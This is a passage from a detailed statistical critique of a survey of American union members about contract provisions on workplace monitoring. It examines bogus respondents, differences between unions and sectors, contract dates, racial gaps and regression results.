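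Even if every member who ticked all six boxes answered at random or in bad faith, excluding them would lower the headline figure only from 38 to 36 percent. The figure for correction would fall from 12 to about 9 percent, a drop of almost a quarter. A few bad answers can greatly distort a small percentage, which is another reason to trust the headline figure more than the smaller ones.

Members who could not date their contract reported provisions more often than those who could name a year, but those who reported any ticked slightly fewer boxes on average, about 2.6 compared with 2.7. Indiscriminate box-ticking therefore does not explain the difference. Members guessing at one or two plausible provisions fits the numbers better.

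### False answers in online panels

Pollsters use the term "bogus respondents" for people who take a survey only for the reward and make no effort to answer truthfully. Mercer tried to count them in an opt-in survey of 11,114 American adults in November 2024, two months before the union interviews began. He asked everyone whether they used a social media platform that does not exist, received payments from a federal railroad agency that closed in 1920, had visited the International Space Station, or had served on a rare type of icebreaker. A truthful respondent would have said no to all four questions, but 18 percent said yes to at least one.

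Many bogus respondents say yes to almost anything. In the same survey, 7 percent of adults answered yes to at least 10 of 15 other questions, many of them about uncommon characteristics. A similar test in 2023 found 8 percent in opt-in samples, compared with 1 to 2 percent in panels that researchers recruited at random. Good Morning America's *How pollsters are (and aren't) fighting fraud* cites a somewhat lower estimate from Pew, that 4 to 7 percent of respondents in opt-in polls are bogus.

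Such rates would make a moderate or large difference to the union survey, depending on how the bogus respondents answered. If they were 7 percent of the sample and all ticked a provision, reported coverage among genuine members would be 33 percent instead of 38. If they all chose "don't know" to get to the next page, it would be 41 percent. At Mercer's 18 percent, the figures would be 24 and 46 percent.

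The 18 percent is probably too pessimistic for YouGov, which recruits and tracks its own panel, whereas Mercer's respondents came through an online marketplace. But YouGov's panel has also produced serious errors. In December 2023, a poll by YouGov and *The Economist* found that 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* reports that only 3 percent of under-30s agreed when Pew put the same question, in the same format, to a panel recruited by mail from a random sample of home addresses.

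A second case is a 2024 YouGov survey for the Bible Society, a British Christian charity. It found that 12 percent of people attended church at least monthly, up from 8 percent in 2018, with a notable rise among the young. The society published the result as *The Quiet Revival*. On 26 March 2026, two weeks after Equitable Growth released the union brief, the society said that the sample was faulty and the report no longer reliable, according to Church Times' *Bible Society says its Quiet Revival report was based on a 'faulty'* (2026).

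YouGov's *Conclusions of investigation into 2024 Bible Society study* attributes the error to fraudulent respondents whom its checks missed, partly because staff did not properly apply some of the available checks. The fraud changed the main result by a few points. YouGov says it has since strengthened its defenses, and that fewer than 1 percent of its British panel members now fail its tests. The statement gives no figure for the American panel or for early 2025.

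YouGov's explanation of why the church survey went wrong is that fraudulent respondents do most harm in groups that are hard to reach, because there are fewer genuine people to interview and because cheats pretend to belong to groups that they expect will receive more surveys. The church survey included extra interviews with regular churchgoers and quotas for young people by ethnicity. The study of union members may have the same problem, since they are also a small group and it needed an unusually large number of them.

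Selecting for an uncommon trait, such as union membership, can raise the share of bogus respondents in a sample. Suppose 1,000 people open a survey, 30 of them are bogus, and half of those 30 claim to belong to a union. If 97 of the 970 genuine respondents belong to one, the union sample would contain 15 bogus and 97 genuine members, and the bogus share would rise from 3 percent to 13 percent. YouGov may have been able to check membership against the same people's earlier answers, which would make false claims harder to sustain, but the brief does not describe any such check.

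The comparison also has limits. Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling's future?* acknowledges that opt-in and random samples can give similar results when a poll measures the opinion of all adults on a topic, and reports errors mainly for rare behaviors and among young adults. An answer that 38 percent of respondents give is not rare. An earlier YouGov survey on a closely related subject also produced a result close to that of a much larger survey. In Hertel-Fernandez's 2024 YouGov survey, 37 percent of respondents reported that their employer monitored their productivity. When Gallup and its partners asked a similar question of the larger sample in early 2025, about 42 percent of employees reported at least a little monitoring of their performance. If YouGov's respondents were saying yes to everything, their figure should have been the higher one.

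The risk of error is greater for comparisons between groups. In a 2022 Pew test, 24 percent of opt-in respondents who identified as Hispanic claimed to have a license to operate a nuclear submarine, compared with 2 percent of other respondents. Among adults under 30, 12 percent made the claim. Pew attributes this to people who answer in bad faith and often falsely claim to be young or Hispanic. In the Equitable Growth survey, young and Hispanic union members reported more contract provisions than other members did, so part of that difference may not be real.

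Hertel-Fernandez could have estimated roughly how common bogus answers were by adding a provision that no contract contains, such as a duty to erase all tracking data every hour, and counting how many members ticked it. In Mercer's survey, removing everyone who failed a trap question cut the share of people who said yes to ten or more items from 7 percent to 1 percent. It cut the advantage an item got from being listed first by only about half, so a trap option would not have solved everything. More common checks, such as removing people who finish too quickly, miss most bogus respondents.

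### Whether members' beliefs are enough

Hertel-Fernandez acknowledges that members' knowledge of their contracts may be inaccurate or incomplete, and that unions differ widely in how much they involve and teach their members. For example, only 41 percent of those asked about their last negotiation said that the union had invited members to bargaining sessions. He argues that the answers still show which protections members *think* they have, and that this "ultimately determines how they approach their jobs" and deal with their employers.

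This is a good reply for some provisions. A right to see scanner data or have an error corrected does little for a warehouse picker who has never heard of it, because somebody has to request it. If 12 percent of members believe they can have data corrected, probably not many more than that will ever try, whatever their contracts contain. Labor Notes likewise argues that when members don't know their contract, employers can take away rights the union won in bargaining.

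The reply is weaker for provisions that work without the member's help. If a contract bans cameras in truck cabs, the ban should protect even drivers who don't know about it. Similarly, a steward who knows the contract can use a dispute clause on behalf of a picker who doesn't. A mistaken belief may also be worse than none, because a worker who wrongly counts on a right to challenge the software's decisions may miss the deadline for filing a grievance.

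The larger problem is that the brief goes beyond members' beliefs and makes claims about what unions do and what contracts contain. It describes unions in finance, information and professional services as the most likely "to be bargaining for" provisions, and advises union leaders to learn from colleagues in sectors where members report more of them. Even if beliefs matter in their own right, that does not support these claims.

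The right advice depends on how many of the 42 percent have a provision without knowing it. If most do, unions need to educate them, and a one-page summary of the contract might do more good than another round of negotiations. If most have no provision, unions need to bargain for one. Hertel-Fernandez recommends both education and bargaining, which is sensible while nobody knows which problem is larger.

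### What union officials report

One way around members' limited knowledge is to ask the people who negotiate. For *Collective Bargaining Practices on AI and Algorithmic Management in European Services Sectors*, Brunnerová, Ceccon and colleagues surveyed unions affiliated with UNI Europa, a European federation of service-sector unions, online between May and September 2023. They received 148 responses from 32 countries. About half came from national union officers, and only 11 percent from shop stewards or delegates in companies. About 71 percent of respondents had negotiated agreements directly.

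Ninety of them answered the question on existing agreements. Of these, 20 percent (about 18 people) said their organization or sector had an agreement addressing AI, 69 percent (about 62) said it had none, and 11 percent (about 10) did not know.

One official in nine did not know, even though the survey was aimed at people involved in bargaining or with an in-depth knowledge of agreements. That is still only about a quarter of the 42 percent who did not know in the American survey. Such a gap would be expected if many of the American respondents answered "don't know" because they were unfamiliar with their contract, and not only because the question was vague.

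The officials were also far more willing to say that they had no agreement. Among respondents who gave a definite answer, 22 percent of the Europeans reported an agreement, compared with 66 percent of the Americans. It is more likely that American members without a provision tended to answer "don't know", where a negotiator would have said no, than that American unions are about three times as successful as European ones. If so, actual coverage would again fall in the lower part of the range from 38 to 80 percent.

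The comparison supports little beyond that. The European survey defined AI as technology for managing workers remotely through data collection and surveillance, which is close to the subject of the American survey. But it asked about agreements addressing AI in general, while the American survey listed six provisions and counted any one of them. The European survey also counted each official once, regardless of the union's size. Officials already interested in AI were presumably more likely to reply, which would make 20 percent too high for the federation as a whole.

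European unions also have less need for some of these clauses. Several officials said that privacy law or works councils, elected bodies that represent employees within a company, already dealt with the matter. The topics the agreements cover suggest that they stay close to the law. Officials could name several topics for each agreement, and more than a fifth of the 176 mentions were of compliance with privacy legislation, the handling of workers' personal data, or restrictions on sharing it. Two were of software that tracks workers' activity.

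Brunnerová and colleagues then read and classified the text of 31 agreements. They had chosen agreements that contained relevant clauses, so the exercise could not show how common such clauses are. Hertel-Fernandez proposes that future research compare members' perceptions with reports from union leaders and employers. Reading the contracts would be a better test. Researchers would have to ask a few hundred respondents to name their employer and local union, obtain the agreements, and check them for the clauses.

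## Which members report provisions

Until someone reads the contracts, differences in what groups of members report are the best available clue to which groups' contracts contain the provisions. Some of these differences are too large to be due to chance. But one group may report more provisions than another because its contracts contain more, because its members know their contracts better, or because they are more inclined to tick boxes on a survey. Most of the published comparisons fit more than one of these explanations.

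### Differences between unions

The brief's appendix, Equitable Growth's *Additional survey results in tables*, gives reported coverage for nine unions but no margins of error. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues did publish standard errors, which measure chance error, for how members of seven of these unions voted. For the share who voted for Kamala Harris, the standard errors were 1.0 to 1.3 times as large as in simple random samples of the same size, and the ratio was higher for some other answers. The margins below assume a ratio of 1.2, so some may be too narrow, and they cover only chance error.

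| Union | Respondents | Reported at least one provision | Margin, in points (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service Employees International Union (SEIU) | 194 | 54.5% | ±8 |
| United Auto Workers (UAW) | 43 | 46.3% | ±18 |
| Teamsters | 72 | 39.2% | ±14 |
| Communications Workers of America (CWA) | 56 | 34.8% | ±15 |
| American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE) | 47 | 24.1% | ±15 |
| United Food and Commercial Workers (UFCW) | 56 | 21.8% | ±13 |
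| American Federation of Teachers (AFT) | 98 | 20.6% | ±10 |
| National Education Association (NEA) | 157 | 17.9% | ±7 |
| AFSCME | 125 | 17.4% | ±8 |

SEIU members clearly reported more provisions than members of the bottom five unions. The order of those five is not meaningful. The UAW, the Teamsters and CWA are hard to rank. The UAW had 43 respondents, so its true figure could be as high as SEIU's or not much above AFGE's.

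These nine unions account for only 848 of the 1,634 respondents. Ignoring the survey weights, about 31 percent of the 848 reported a provision, compared with about 45 percent of everyone else. Excluding SEIU, the figure for the nine drops to 25 percent. The appendix has no results for any other unions, so the comparison leaves out about half of the sample, the half that reported provisions more often.

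The gap between SEIU and AFSCME is the most puzzling result. Both unions represent many state and local government employees and many workers in health care and social services, yet their reported coverage differs by 37 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 12 points either way. Chance might explain some of that gap, but not nearly all of it.

SEIU's contracts may simply contain more provisions. For example, the agreement between California and SEIU Local 1000, the union's branch for state employees, covers monitoring. It applies to about 107,000 full-time-equivalent jobs, according to CalHR's *Summary of Collective Bargaining Agreement*. Under SEIU Local 1000's *Article 21* (2025), employees can file a grievance if they believe the state is using technology to harass them. The state also may not use computer log-on times or door-card records as the sole source of attendance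 reporting.

Even this contract doesn't settle how its members should have answered. An office worker could count the right to file a grievance as a right to dispute decisions, or could decide that it covers only harassment. The answer is much clearer for call-center employees, because the state must notify them before it starts monitoring their calls and must promptly give them a copy of any report. One large contract also cannot show that SEIU's contracts are generally stronger than AFSCME's. *Electronic Monitoring and Surveillance in the Workplace*, the AFSCME training slides that also contain its sample clauses, provides weak evidence about AFSCME. The slides offer negotiators "limited sample language", which could mean that the union has few such clauses or only that it has put together a short selection.

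SEIU members may also know more about their contracts because they hear more from their union. In the election study, which used the same respondents, 15 percent of SEIU members said their local never sent them information about the federal government, compared with 38 percent of AFSCME members. For state and local government, the figures were 15 and 27 percent.

Among the other unions, though, more communication does not correspond to more reported coverage. Only 13 percent of NEA members and 13 percent of AFT members received no information about state or local government, so teachers hear from their unions about as much as SEIU members do, yet about one in five reported a provision. The Teamsters send out less information than either teachers' union, but their members reported about twice as many provisions. These figures cover political information, which is a poor proxy for information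 about the contract.

The gap is also so large that differences in members' knowledge are unlikely to explain it alone. If both unions had the same actual coverage, and nobody reported a provision that wasn't there, SEIU members with a provision would have to be three times as likely to know about it as AFSCME members. Actual coverage would also have to be at least 54.5 percent in both unions, so at least two-thirds of the AFSCME members with a provision would have failed to report it.

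The two unions also differ in the jobs they cover. SEIU represents many janitors and security guards who work for private contractors, while AFSCME's members are more concentrated in government. The published results by union don't adjust for occupation, age or race, so they don't show how much of the gap would remain between SEIU and AFSCME caseworkers of the same age. Comparing a few dozen contracts from AFSCME's database with SEIU contracts for similar jobs would do much to explain the gap.

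### Differences between sectors

Hertel-Fernandez found no large difference in reported coverage between government and private employees. This is surprising given the results by union. NEA, AFT, AFSCME and AFGE members work mostly for government, and about 19 percent of the 427 in the sample reported provisions.

If half the sample worked for government, as union members do nationally, and 38 percent of those government employees reported a provision, then nearly 60 percent of government employees outside these four unions must have reported one. The calculation ignores the weights and treats everyone in the four unions as a government employee, so the true figure could well be lower. But reporting rates must still differ widely within the public sector.

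Members in the Postal Service and in protective services, which include police officers and firefighters, were among those who reported the most provisions, while members in education were among those who reported the fewest. Comparing government with private employers is therefore not very informative, since postal workers and teachers are both public employees but their answers differed more than those of the average public and private employee.

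Other high-ranking sectors included construction, transportation, finance and information. Retail was near the bottom, consistent with the low figure for UFCW, the main union of grocery workers. Hertel-Fernandez warns against reading too much into the smallest groups, such as the 23 respondents in financial services and the 27 in leisure and hospitality. At those sizes, a result near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 23 to 25 points, so a true rate of 30 percent could easily show up as 50.

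Contrary to the brief's own advice, both the summary and the discussion of results list finance among the leading sectors, despite its having only 23 respondents. Health care is missing from the summary's list of sectors where provisions are most common, but the recommendations name it first among the sectors from which other union leaders should learn. Manufacturing is one of the three lowest sectors in the discussion of results, while the UAW, whose core membership builds cars, has the second-highest figure of the nine unions. These two results may not conflict, since the UAW figure is based on 43 respondents, some of whom work outside manufacturing.

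### The date of the contract

Hertel-Fernandez found that members whose contract was last negotiated in 2021 or earlier were the most likely to report a provision, even though tracking tools have become more common. The figures below cover the 985 members who could name that year.

| Last negotiated | Respondents | Any provision | Notice | Explanation | Limits | Access | Correction | Dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
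| 2021 or earlier | 158 | 51.5% | 30.1% | 25.1% | 17.3% | 17.3% | 16.8% | 21.2% |
| 2022 | 173 | 22.7% | 12.4% | 10.8% | 11.6% | 9.8% | 7.5% | 10.9% |
| 2023 | 253 | 30.8% | 19.5% | 12.6% | 14.3% | 11.2% | 8.5% | 13.1% |
| 2024 or 2025 | 401 | 36.0% | 21.4% | 18.3% | 15.2% | 13.8% | 14.0% | 19.6% |

The margins of error for "any provision" are roughly 9 percentage points for the oldest group, 7 for 2022 and 2023, and 6 for the newest, so sampling error does not explain the high figure for old contracts. From 2022 onward, reported coverage rises as expected, from 22.7 to 36.0 percent, so only the oldest group needs explaining.

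Old contracts may really contain more provisions. But the question asked when the union last negotiated the contract, and that date is a poor guide to the age of any clause in it, because unions and employers usually carry most of the old text into the new agreement. When SEIU Local 1000 (2023) negotiated with California, it proposed the clauses on electronic monitoring and call centers as "rollover language", meaning text kept from the previous contract. A member covered by that deal would correctly answer 2023, although the clauses were older.

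Rollover makes the result harder to explain. If unions rarely give up a clause, a renewed contract should contain at least as many provisions as the one it replaced. Old contracts could then have more provisions only if the unions that had gone more than three years without a new one differed in some other way. For example, they might be concentrated in industries with long agreements. This remains possible because the published figures don't adjust the results by date for union or sector.

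Members may also need time to learn what a contract contains. Hertel-Fernandez argues that this cannot fully explain the pattern, because growing familiarity should affect reports of each provision in a similar way. Instead, explanation was more common in older contracts, limits on data collection hardly varied with contract age, and the rights to correct data and dispute decisions were common in both very old and very new contracts.

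The data give this argument little support. All six provisions were most common in the oldest group, least common in the 2022 group, and then rose in both later periods, differing mainly in how steep the drop was. Members might also learn about some provisions faster than others. They can learn of a notice clause whenever the employer sends a notice, but a driver may never hear of a ban on cab cameras because no camera ever appears. The gap between the oldest group and the 2022 group was in fact largest for notice, at about 18 points, and smallest for limits, at about 6.

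A better argument for the same conclusion is that members with contracts from 2022 reported far fewer provisions than those with contracts from 2024 or 2025. The 2022 group had had two or three years to learn about their contracts, while the newer group had had a year or less, so the 2022 group should have reported more if time to learn mattered most. Learning could still play a part if the newest contracts contained enough extra provisions to outweigh its effect.

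Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026) reports that the NewsGuild, a journalists' union within CWA, has 85 to 90 contracts with explicit AI provisions. But that count covers AI of every kind, and many of the contracts may postdate the survey's interviews, which ended in February 2025.

Some members may have given the wrong year, an explanation Hertel-Fernandez does not discuss. Respondents typed in the year themselves, and anyone who guessed or entered the year they were hired could easily end up in the oldest group, because it includes every year before 2022 while the others cover only one or two years each. If people who guessed the year also guessed at the provisions, their answers would push up reported coverage in that group.

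A small number of guessers could produce the oldest group's rate of 51.5 percent. The other three groups combined reported provisions at a rate of about 32 percent. If genuine members of the oldest group did the same, and every guesser ticked at least one provision, 46 guessers among the group's 158 respondents would be enough. That is under 5 percent of the 985 members who named a year, and bogus respondents are about that common in many opt-in polls. Nearly all the guessers would have to be in the oldest group, so careless answers probably explain only part of the excess. But members who could not name a year also reported more provisions than those who could, which makes guessing more plausible here.

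#### How a training slide misreads the dates

The table is easy to misread, and AFSCME seems to have done so. A slide in the July 2026 training material for union staff says that about a third of members reported a provision and that "Half were in place before 2022". The slide cites no source, but its figures match the 34.7 percent of the 985 members who reported a provision and the 51.5 percent in the oldest group.

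The 51.5 percent is the share of members *with old contracts* who reported a provision. The slide turns it into the share of provisions that are old. Multiplying each group's percentage by its number of respondents gives about 81 members with a provision in the oldest group, 39 in the 2022 group, 78 in the 2023 group and 144 in the newest. The total is about 343 before rounding, so the oldest group accounts for 24 percent of the members who reported a provision. (The calculation combines weighted percentages with unweighted counts, so "about a quarter" is as precise as it can be.)

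That quarter also doesn't show how many provisions were in place before 2022. Provisions can roll over from one contract to the next, so a contract renewed in 2024 may include a camera clause from the 1990s. The share of provisions from before 2022 could be well above a quarter, perhaps even half, but the survey doesn't provide enough information to tell.

The mistake matters somewhat in practice because the slides later show how to update old camera clauses, and the claim that half of all provisions predate 2022 makes those updates look more urgent.

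### How the union bargained

Hertel-Fernandez asked members who remembered the last negotiation whether their local had done any of four things: formed a bargaining committee with members, prepared to strike, surveyed members, or invited them to bargaining sessions. Two of these were associated with more provisions. Members whose local had prepared to strike were about 7 percentage points more likely to report a provision, and so were members whose local had invited them to sessions. After he adjusted for sector, union and members' characteristics, both associations remained, and bargaining committees were also associated with more provisions.

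A seven-point difference is meaningful when the average is 38 percent. The brief suggests that unions may bargain over technology more often in contentious disputes, and that members who take part may raise concerns about monitoring. Both are plausible. A dispatcher at an open session can describe how the tracking system affects a shift, which a negotiator at headquarters may not know.

Hertel-Fernandez says these results do not show that the tactics caused unions to win provisions. A well-organized local is more likely to prepare for a strike, open its bargaining sessions and win clauses on monitoring, so all three could result from its strength. Adjusting for the national union doesn't remove this problem, because locals of the same union differ greatly. Federal employees and many state and local employees are also legally barred from striking, so differences in strike preparation also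 reflect differences in bargaining rights.

Open sessions could raise reported coverage without changing any contract, by making members more aware of the provisions they already have. If half of all members had a provision, and 76 percent of those invited to sessions knew about theirs compared with 62 percent of the others, that difference in awareness alone would produce the full 7-point gap. The brief mentions that participation may make members more aware of provisions, but it describes the result as a difference in what unions "include" in their contracts.

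Another problem is that the tactics are from the most recent negotiation, while the provision may have been carried over from an earlier one. A local that invited members to its sessions in 2024 could have had its camera clause for 30 years, in which case no tactic used in 2024 could have won it.

The question format might also have contributed to the result. Both questions asked members to select all that apply, and people who tick many boxes on one list tend to do so on another. But that habit would link all four practices to more provisions, and the brief reports no such link for surveying members, the most common of the four at 70 percent. This is modest evidence that the result also reflects something about the unions or their members' knowledge.

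### Age, gender, education and region

Younger members reported more provisions than older ones, and men more than women. Black and Hispanic members reported more than White members, members with less formal education more than better-educated ones, and Southerners more than Midwesterners. Hertel-Fernandez gives the direction of these differences in the text but not their size.

Teachers may account for some of this. NEA and AFT members make up 16 percent of the respondents, and most American teachers are women with at least a bachelor's degree. Fewer than one in five of these 255 members reported a provision, which lowers the figures for women and for graduates. Hertel-Fernandez describes adjusting for sector and union in the results on bargaining tactics, but not in those on members' characteristics, so a difference between men and women could reflect one between construction workers and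 teachers.

Differences in monitoring by employers are a less likely explanation for the education result. Equitable Growth's earlier survey of workers in general (2024) found similar levels of monitoring among people with more and less schooling. If provisions depended only on how much workers are monitored, reported coverage should also be similar across education levels.

The results for young and Hispanic members deserve the most suspicion, since bogus respondents often claim to be young or Hispanic. Mercer suggests they may claim to be Hispanic because surveys often ask about ethnicity with a yes-or-no question, and bogus respondents tend to say yes whatever the topic.

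A small number of bogus respondents could create a false difference. If 15 of every 100 people who identified as Hispanic were bogus and ticked a provision, and the other 85 reported provisions at the average rate of 38 percent, the group's figure would be 47 percent. The share of bogus respondents among Hispanic union members in this survey is unknown. The pattern gives no particular reason to doubt the result for Black members, so that result is the stronger part of the evidence on race.

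### Is bargaining narrowing racial inequality?

Hertel-Fernandez draws his most ambitious conclusion from the results on race. In the 2024 survey, 65 percent of White workers reported some electronic monitoring, compared with 82 percent of Black and 73 percent of Hispanic workers. Because Black and Hispanic union members now report more provisions than White members, he writes that union representation "may be helping to close such disparities". He makes the claim more strongly at the end of the brief, writing that collective bargaining "appears to be addressing" racial inequality in exposure.

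Of the six provisions, only a limit on data collection would reduce exposure to monitoring. The others could make monitoring fairer or easier to challenge, but they would not change the gap between 65 and 82 percent.

A more defensible claim is that bargaining narrows inequality in *unprotected* monitoring. Testing this would require knowing how many Black, Hispanic and White union members are monitored without any provision, and how this compares with non-union workers. The survey did not ask members whether their employer monitored them, and the 2024 figures by race cover all workers, most of whom are not in unions. Because 85 percent of union workers reported being monitored, compared with 64 percent of other workers, the racial gap among union workers could be much smaller than in the workforce as a whole.

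Black members might instead have more provisions because they work in more heavily monitored jobs. Equitable Growth's 2024 report attributes the racial gap in monitoring to the occupations and industries in which people work, and a union whose members are heavily monitored has more reason to bargain over monitoring. If coverage rose in proportion to monitoring and 35 percent of White members had a provision, about 44 percent of Black members would have one. The survey would then show a 9-point difference in favor of Black members, even though a monitored Black worker would be no better protected than a monitored White worker.

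The sectors with the most monitoring are generally not the ones where union members report the most provisions, which is some evidence against this explanation. But each sector includes many kinds of jobs (a hospital employs both surgeons and orderlies), so a link between monitoring and provisions could exist among individual jobs without showing up in sector averages.

SEIU membership could also explain part of the racial difference. SEIU members are 12 percent of the respondents but about 17 percent of those who reported a provision. If Black and Hispanic workers are more common in SEIU than in other unions, whatever makes SEIU's reporting rate unusually high will also raise theirs. Comparing members of different races within SEIU would show whether a difference remains.

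Even if the provisions exist and work well, they would do little to change inequality among all workers, because only one worker in ten belongs to a union. If 50 percent of Black members and 35 percent of White members had a provision, and both groups were unionized at the national rate, about 5 percent of all Black workers would be union members with a provision, compared with 3.5 percent of White workers. That 1.5-point difference is much smaller than the 17-point gap in monitoring.

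The racial gap is also wider for automated scheduling, which the six provisions barely address. In 2024, 52 percent of Black workers and 46 percent of Hispanic workers said a computer system set their schedules at least some of the time, compared with 30 percent of White workers.

The results count against the reasonable worry that unions win these provisions mainly for their White or highly educated members. Nothing in the survey suggests that Black members are less likely to be covered, and they may be more likely. Finding out whether they are therefore less exposed to unfair monitoring would require data on both monitoring and contracts from the same workers.

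## Whether members with provisions understand and influence the technology

Members who reported a provision were more likely to say that they understood tracking tools and had a say over technology at work. Hertel-Fernandez concludes that provisions "do appear to be working for many of those workers". He bases this on how strongly members agreed with two statements, "I understand how electronic and automated tracking tools affect my job" and "I have meaningful input into how technology is used at my job". Members answered on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or chose "don't know".

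The statement about understanding covers only tracking tools, while the one about input covers every kind of technology at work. A nurse who helped choose a hospital's record-keeping software could truthfully claim input even if nobody consulted her about the badge that logs her location. The brief blurs this difference. On the web page, for example, Hertel-Fernandez captions a chart of answers to the input statement as showing input "over AMS tools".

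Members also rated their own understanding, which nobody tested. Those whose employer doesn't track them have no obvious answer. One might agree, knowing that the tools don't affect the job, and another might choose "don't know". The survey had no question about exposure, so nobody can separate them from members who are tracked.

### What members answered

| | Agree or strongly agree | Neither | Disagree or strongly disagree | Don't know |
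|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 49% | 17% (calculated) | 14% | about 20% |
| Input | 38% | 18% | 34% | 10% |

Thirty-four percent of members said they lack input, although Hertel-Fernandez writes in the brief's overview that a majority "say they lack input". The share reaches 52 percent if neutral answers count as a lack of input, and 62 percent if "don't know" answers count too. He treats understanding differently, writing that "most" members feel they understand their employer's tools. That is true only if "don't know" answers are excluded, which raises the share from 49 to about 61 percent. With the same exclusion, 42 percent of members say they have input and 38 percent say they lack it.

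Members were close to evenly divided on whether they had input. Agreement led disagreement by 4 points, which is within the margin of error of roughly 5 points if weighting widens it as much as in the election study. Many of those without input felt strongly about it, and "strongly disagree" was the most common single answer. The two kinds of agreement add up to 38 percent, so at least one of them has 19 percent or more, and "strongly disagree" must have at least that much too. That leaves no more than about 15 percent for plain "disagree".

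Union members do not clearly have more say than other workers. The polling company Gallup surveyed more than 18,000 working adults in the same two months. According to Gallup's *Employees With Influence on Tech Adoption Are More Satisfied*, 12 percent of employees had a lot of influence over which technologies their workplace adopts, and another 25 percent had some. Together they make up 37 percent, almost the same as the 38 percent of union members who reported input.

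However, Gallup asked how much influence people had over adopting technology, while the union survey asked whether they agreed with a statement about its use. *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* explains that agree-or-disagree questions inflate agreement, so the union figure may be somewhat too high by comparison.

However, union members may judge "meaningful" input by a higher standard. In *The Worker Voice Gap*, Hertel-Fernandez and Kochan (2026) found that workers represented by a union had a larger gap than non-union workers between the influence they wanted over new technologies and the influence they had, partly because they wanted more input. A union member and a non-union worker with the same amount of say could therefore answer differently.

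### The knowledge-input gap

Members who said they understood the tools better were also more likely to report input. The share reporting input was 14 percent among those who strongly disagreed that they understood the tools, 21 percent among those who neither agreed nor disagreed, 52 percent among those who agreed and 72 percent among those who strongly agreed.

Even so, about a quarter of union members agreed that they understood tracking tools but disagreed that they had influence over technology, according to Hertel-Fernandez, who calls this the "knowledge-input gap."

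The published shares don't support that figure if it means a quarter of all members. Forty-nine percent of members said they understood the tools, and between 28 and 48 percent of that group, or 14 to 24 percent of all members, did not report input. The share would reach 24 percent only if everyone who said they understood the tools had chosen "agree" rather than "strongly agree", and it would still include people who were neutral about their input or didn't know.

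A rough estimate is possible with two assumptions. The first is that three in five of the members who understood the tools chose "agree" and the rest chose "strongly agree". The second is that, among members who did not report input, the same share actively disagreed as in the whole sample (34 of 62).

| Members who understand the tools and … | As a share of | Result (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| disagree that they have input | all members | 11% |
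| disagree that they have input | members who understand | 22% |
| do not agree that they have input | all members | 20% |
| do not agree that they have input | members with an opinion on understanding | 25% |
| do not agree that they have input | members who understand | 40% |

"About a quarter" therefore has two possible readings, though neither fits the wording exactly. It could be a share of the members who understand the tools, which would put the gap at about 12 percent of all members. It could also be a share of everyone with an opinion on understanding, with neutral answers counted as a lack of input, which would put the gap at about 20 percent of all members.

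The same assumptions imply that about 9 percent of members reported input without saying they understood tracking tools. This would be strange if they meant input on tracking, so some of them may have been thinking of other technology.

Hertel-Fernandez suggests that research on improving members' understanding of their contracts could help close the gap. It might, if members have rights that they don't know how to use. But members in the gap already say they understand the tools. If a driver knows how the cab camera scores him but his contract gives him no say over it, he would gain little from reading the contract more closely.

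### What the regressions compare

Hertel-Fernandez used regressions to estimate whether provisions are associated with understanding and input, holding constant members' demographic characteristics, sector and union. He scored answers from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree") and, for each statement, left out members who answered "don't know".

| Difference in points on the five-point scale | Understanding | Understanding, with controls | Input | Input, with controls |
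|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports any provision | 0.76 | 0.55 | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Each additional provision | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.21 |

Without controls, members who reported any provision scored on average 0.76 points higher on understanding than everyone else. With controls, the difference for input was 0.75 points, the same as if three in four members with a provision had answered one step higher than similar members without one.

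These differences are large, and chance does not explain them. The margins of error are only about 0.12 to 0.16 points.

The comparison group is the bigger problem. The regressions on input include more than 1,450 respondents, but only about 950 members could say whether their contract had a provision, so Hertel-Fernandez must have counted those who did not know as having none. In the full sample, members who did not know make up about two-thirds of the group without a reported provision. The regressions therefore mostly compare members who know of a provision with members who don't know whether their contract has one.

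Suppose members with a provision average 4.0 on understanding, members who say they have none average 3.7, and members who don't know whether they have one average 3.0. Combined, the last two groups would average about 3.2, and the regression would give a difference of nearly 0.8, close to the published one. But among members who know whether they have a provision, the difference would be only 0.3.

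Hertel-Fernandez reports that leaving out respondents who answered "don't know" made little difference to his results on bargaining tactics and members' characteristics. He does not mention doing the same check for understanding and input. The check matters more there, because members who pay little attention to these issues may know neither what their contract says nor how the tools work.

The published sample size for understanding without controls also looks wrong. Both the brief and the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's separate appendix list it as 1,456, compared with 1,286 with controls. About a fifth of members had no opinion on understanding, so excluding them should leave roughly 1,300 even without controls. The same 1,456 is listed for input with controls, so someone probably copied it into the wrong column.

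### Do additional provisions add anything?

According to Hertel-Fernandez, the results for each additional provision suggest that more comprehensive contracts do more to help members understand the tools and feel they have input. The numbers barely support this claim, at least about members' understanding.

The published rise of 0.21 points in understanding per provision could come from the first provision alone. If only the first provision mattered, members with one to six provisions would all score the same, 0.76 points higher than members with none. Given how many members reported each number of provisions, a regression on that number would still find a rise of about 0.19 points per provision, because it fits one straight line to everyone, including the 62 percent with none. That is too close to the published figure to tell the two apart.

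The same calculation for input gives about 0.26, compared with the published 0.31. Additional provisions could therefore have some effect, but a small one. Repeating the regression only among members who reported at least one provision would be a much better test.

### Having an opinion at all

Hertel-Fernandez also found that members with more provisions were less likely to answer "don't know" to the two statements. He suggests that provisions give workers the information they need to form an opinion.

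The brief's PDF and the separate appendix give different sizes for this result. The table in the PDF gives 0.21 without controls and 0.15 with them for understanding, and 0.31 and 0.21 for input. These match the figures for each additional provision in the table above, which measure something else. The appendix gives 0.07 and 0.05 for understanding, and 0.03 and 0.02 for input. Each additional provision would then be associated with a rise of 7 percentage points in the chance of having an opinion on understanding, or 5 with controls.

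The appendix must be right, because the PDF's figures without controls are impossible. About 80 percent of members had an opinion on understanding, so even if every member who reported a provision had an opinion, the rise per provision could not exceed about 0.08. The equivalent limit for input is about 0.04.

The correct figure for understanding is close to its maximum, so nearly everyone who reported a provision must have had an opinion. Nearly all the members without an opinion were therefore in the other group, two-thirds of whom had already answered "don't know" about their contract. The result is weak evidence that provisions inform members, because much of it may come from people who answered "don't know" to one question about tracking tools and then to the next.

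### Which provisions go with understanding and input

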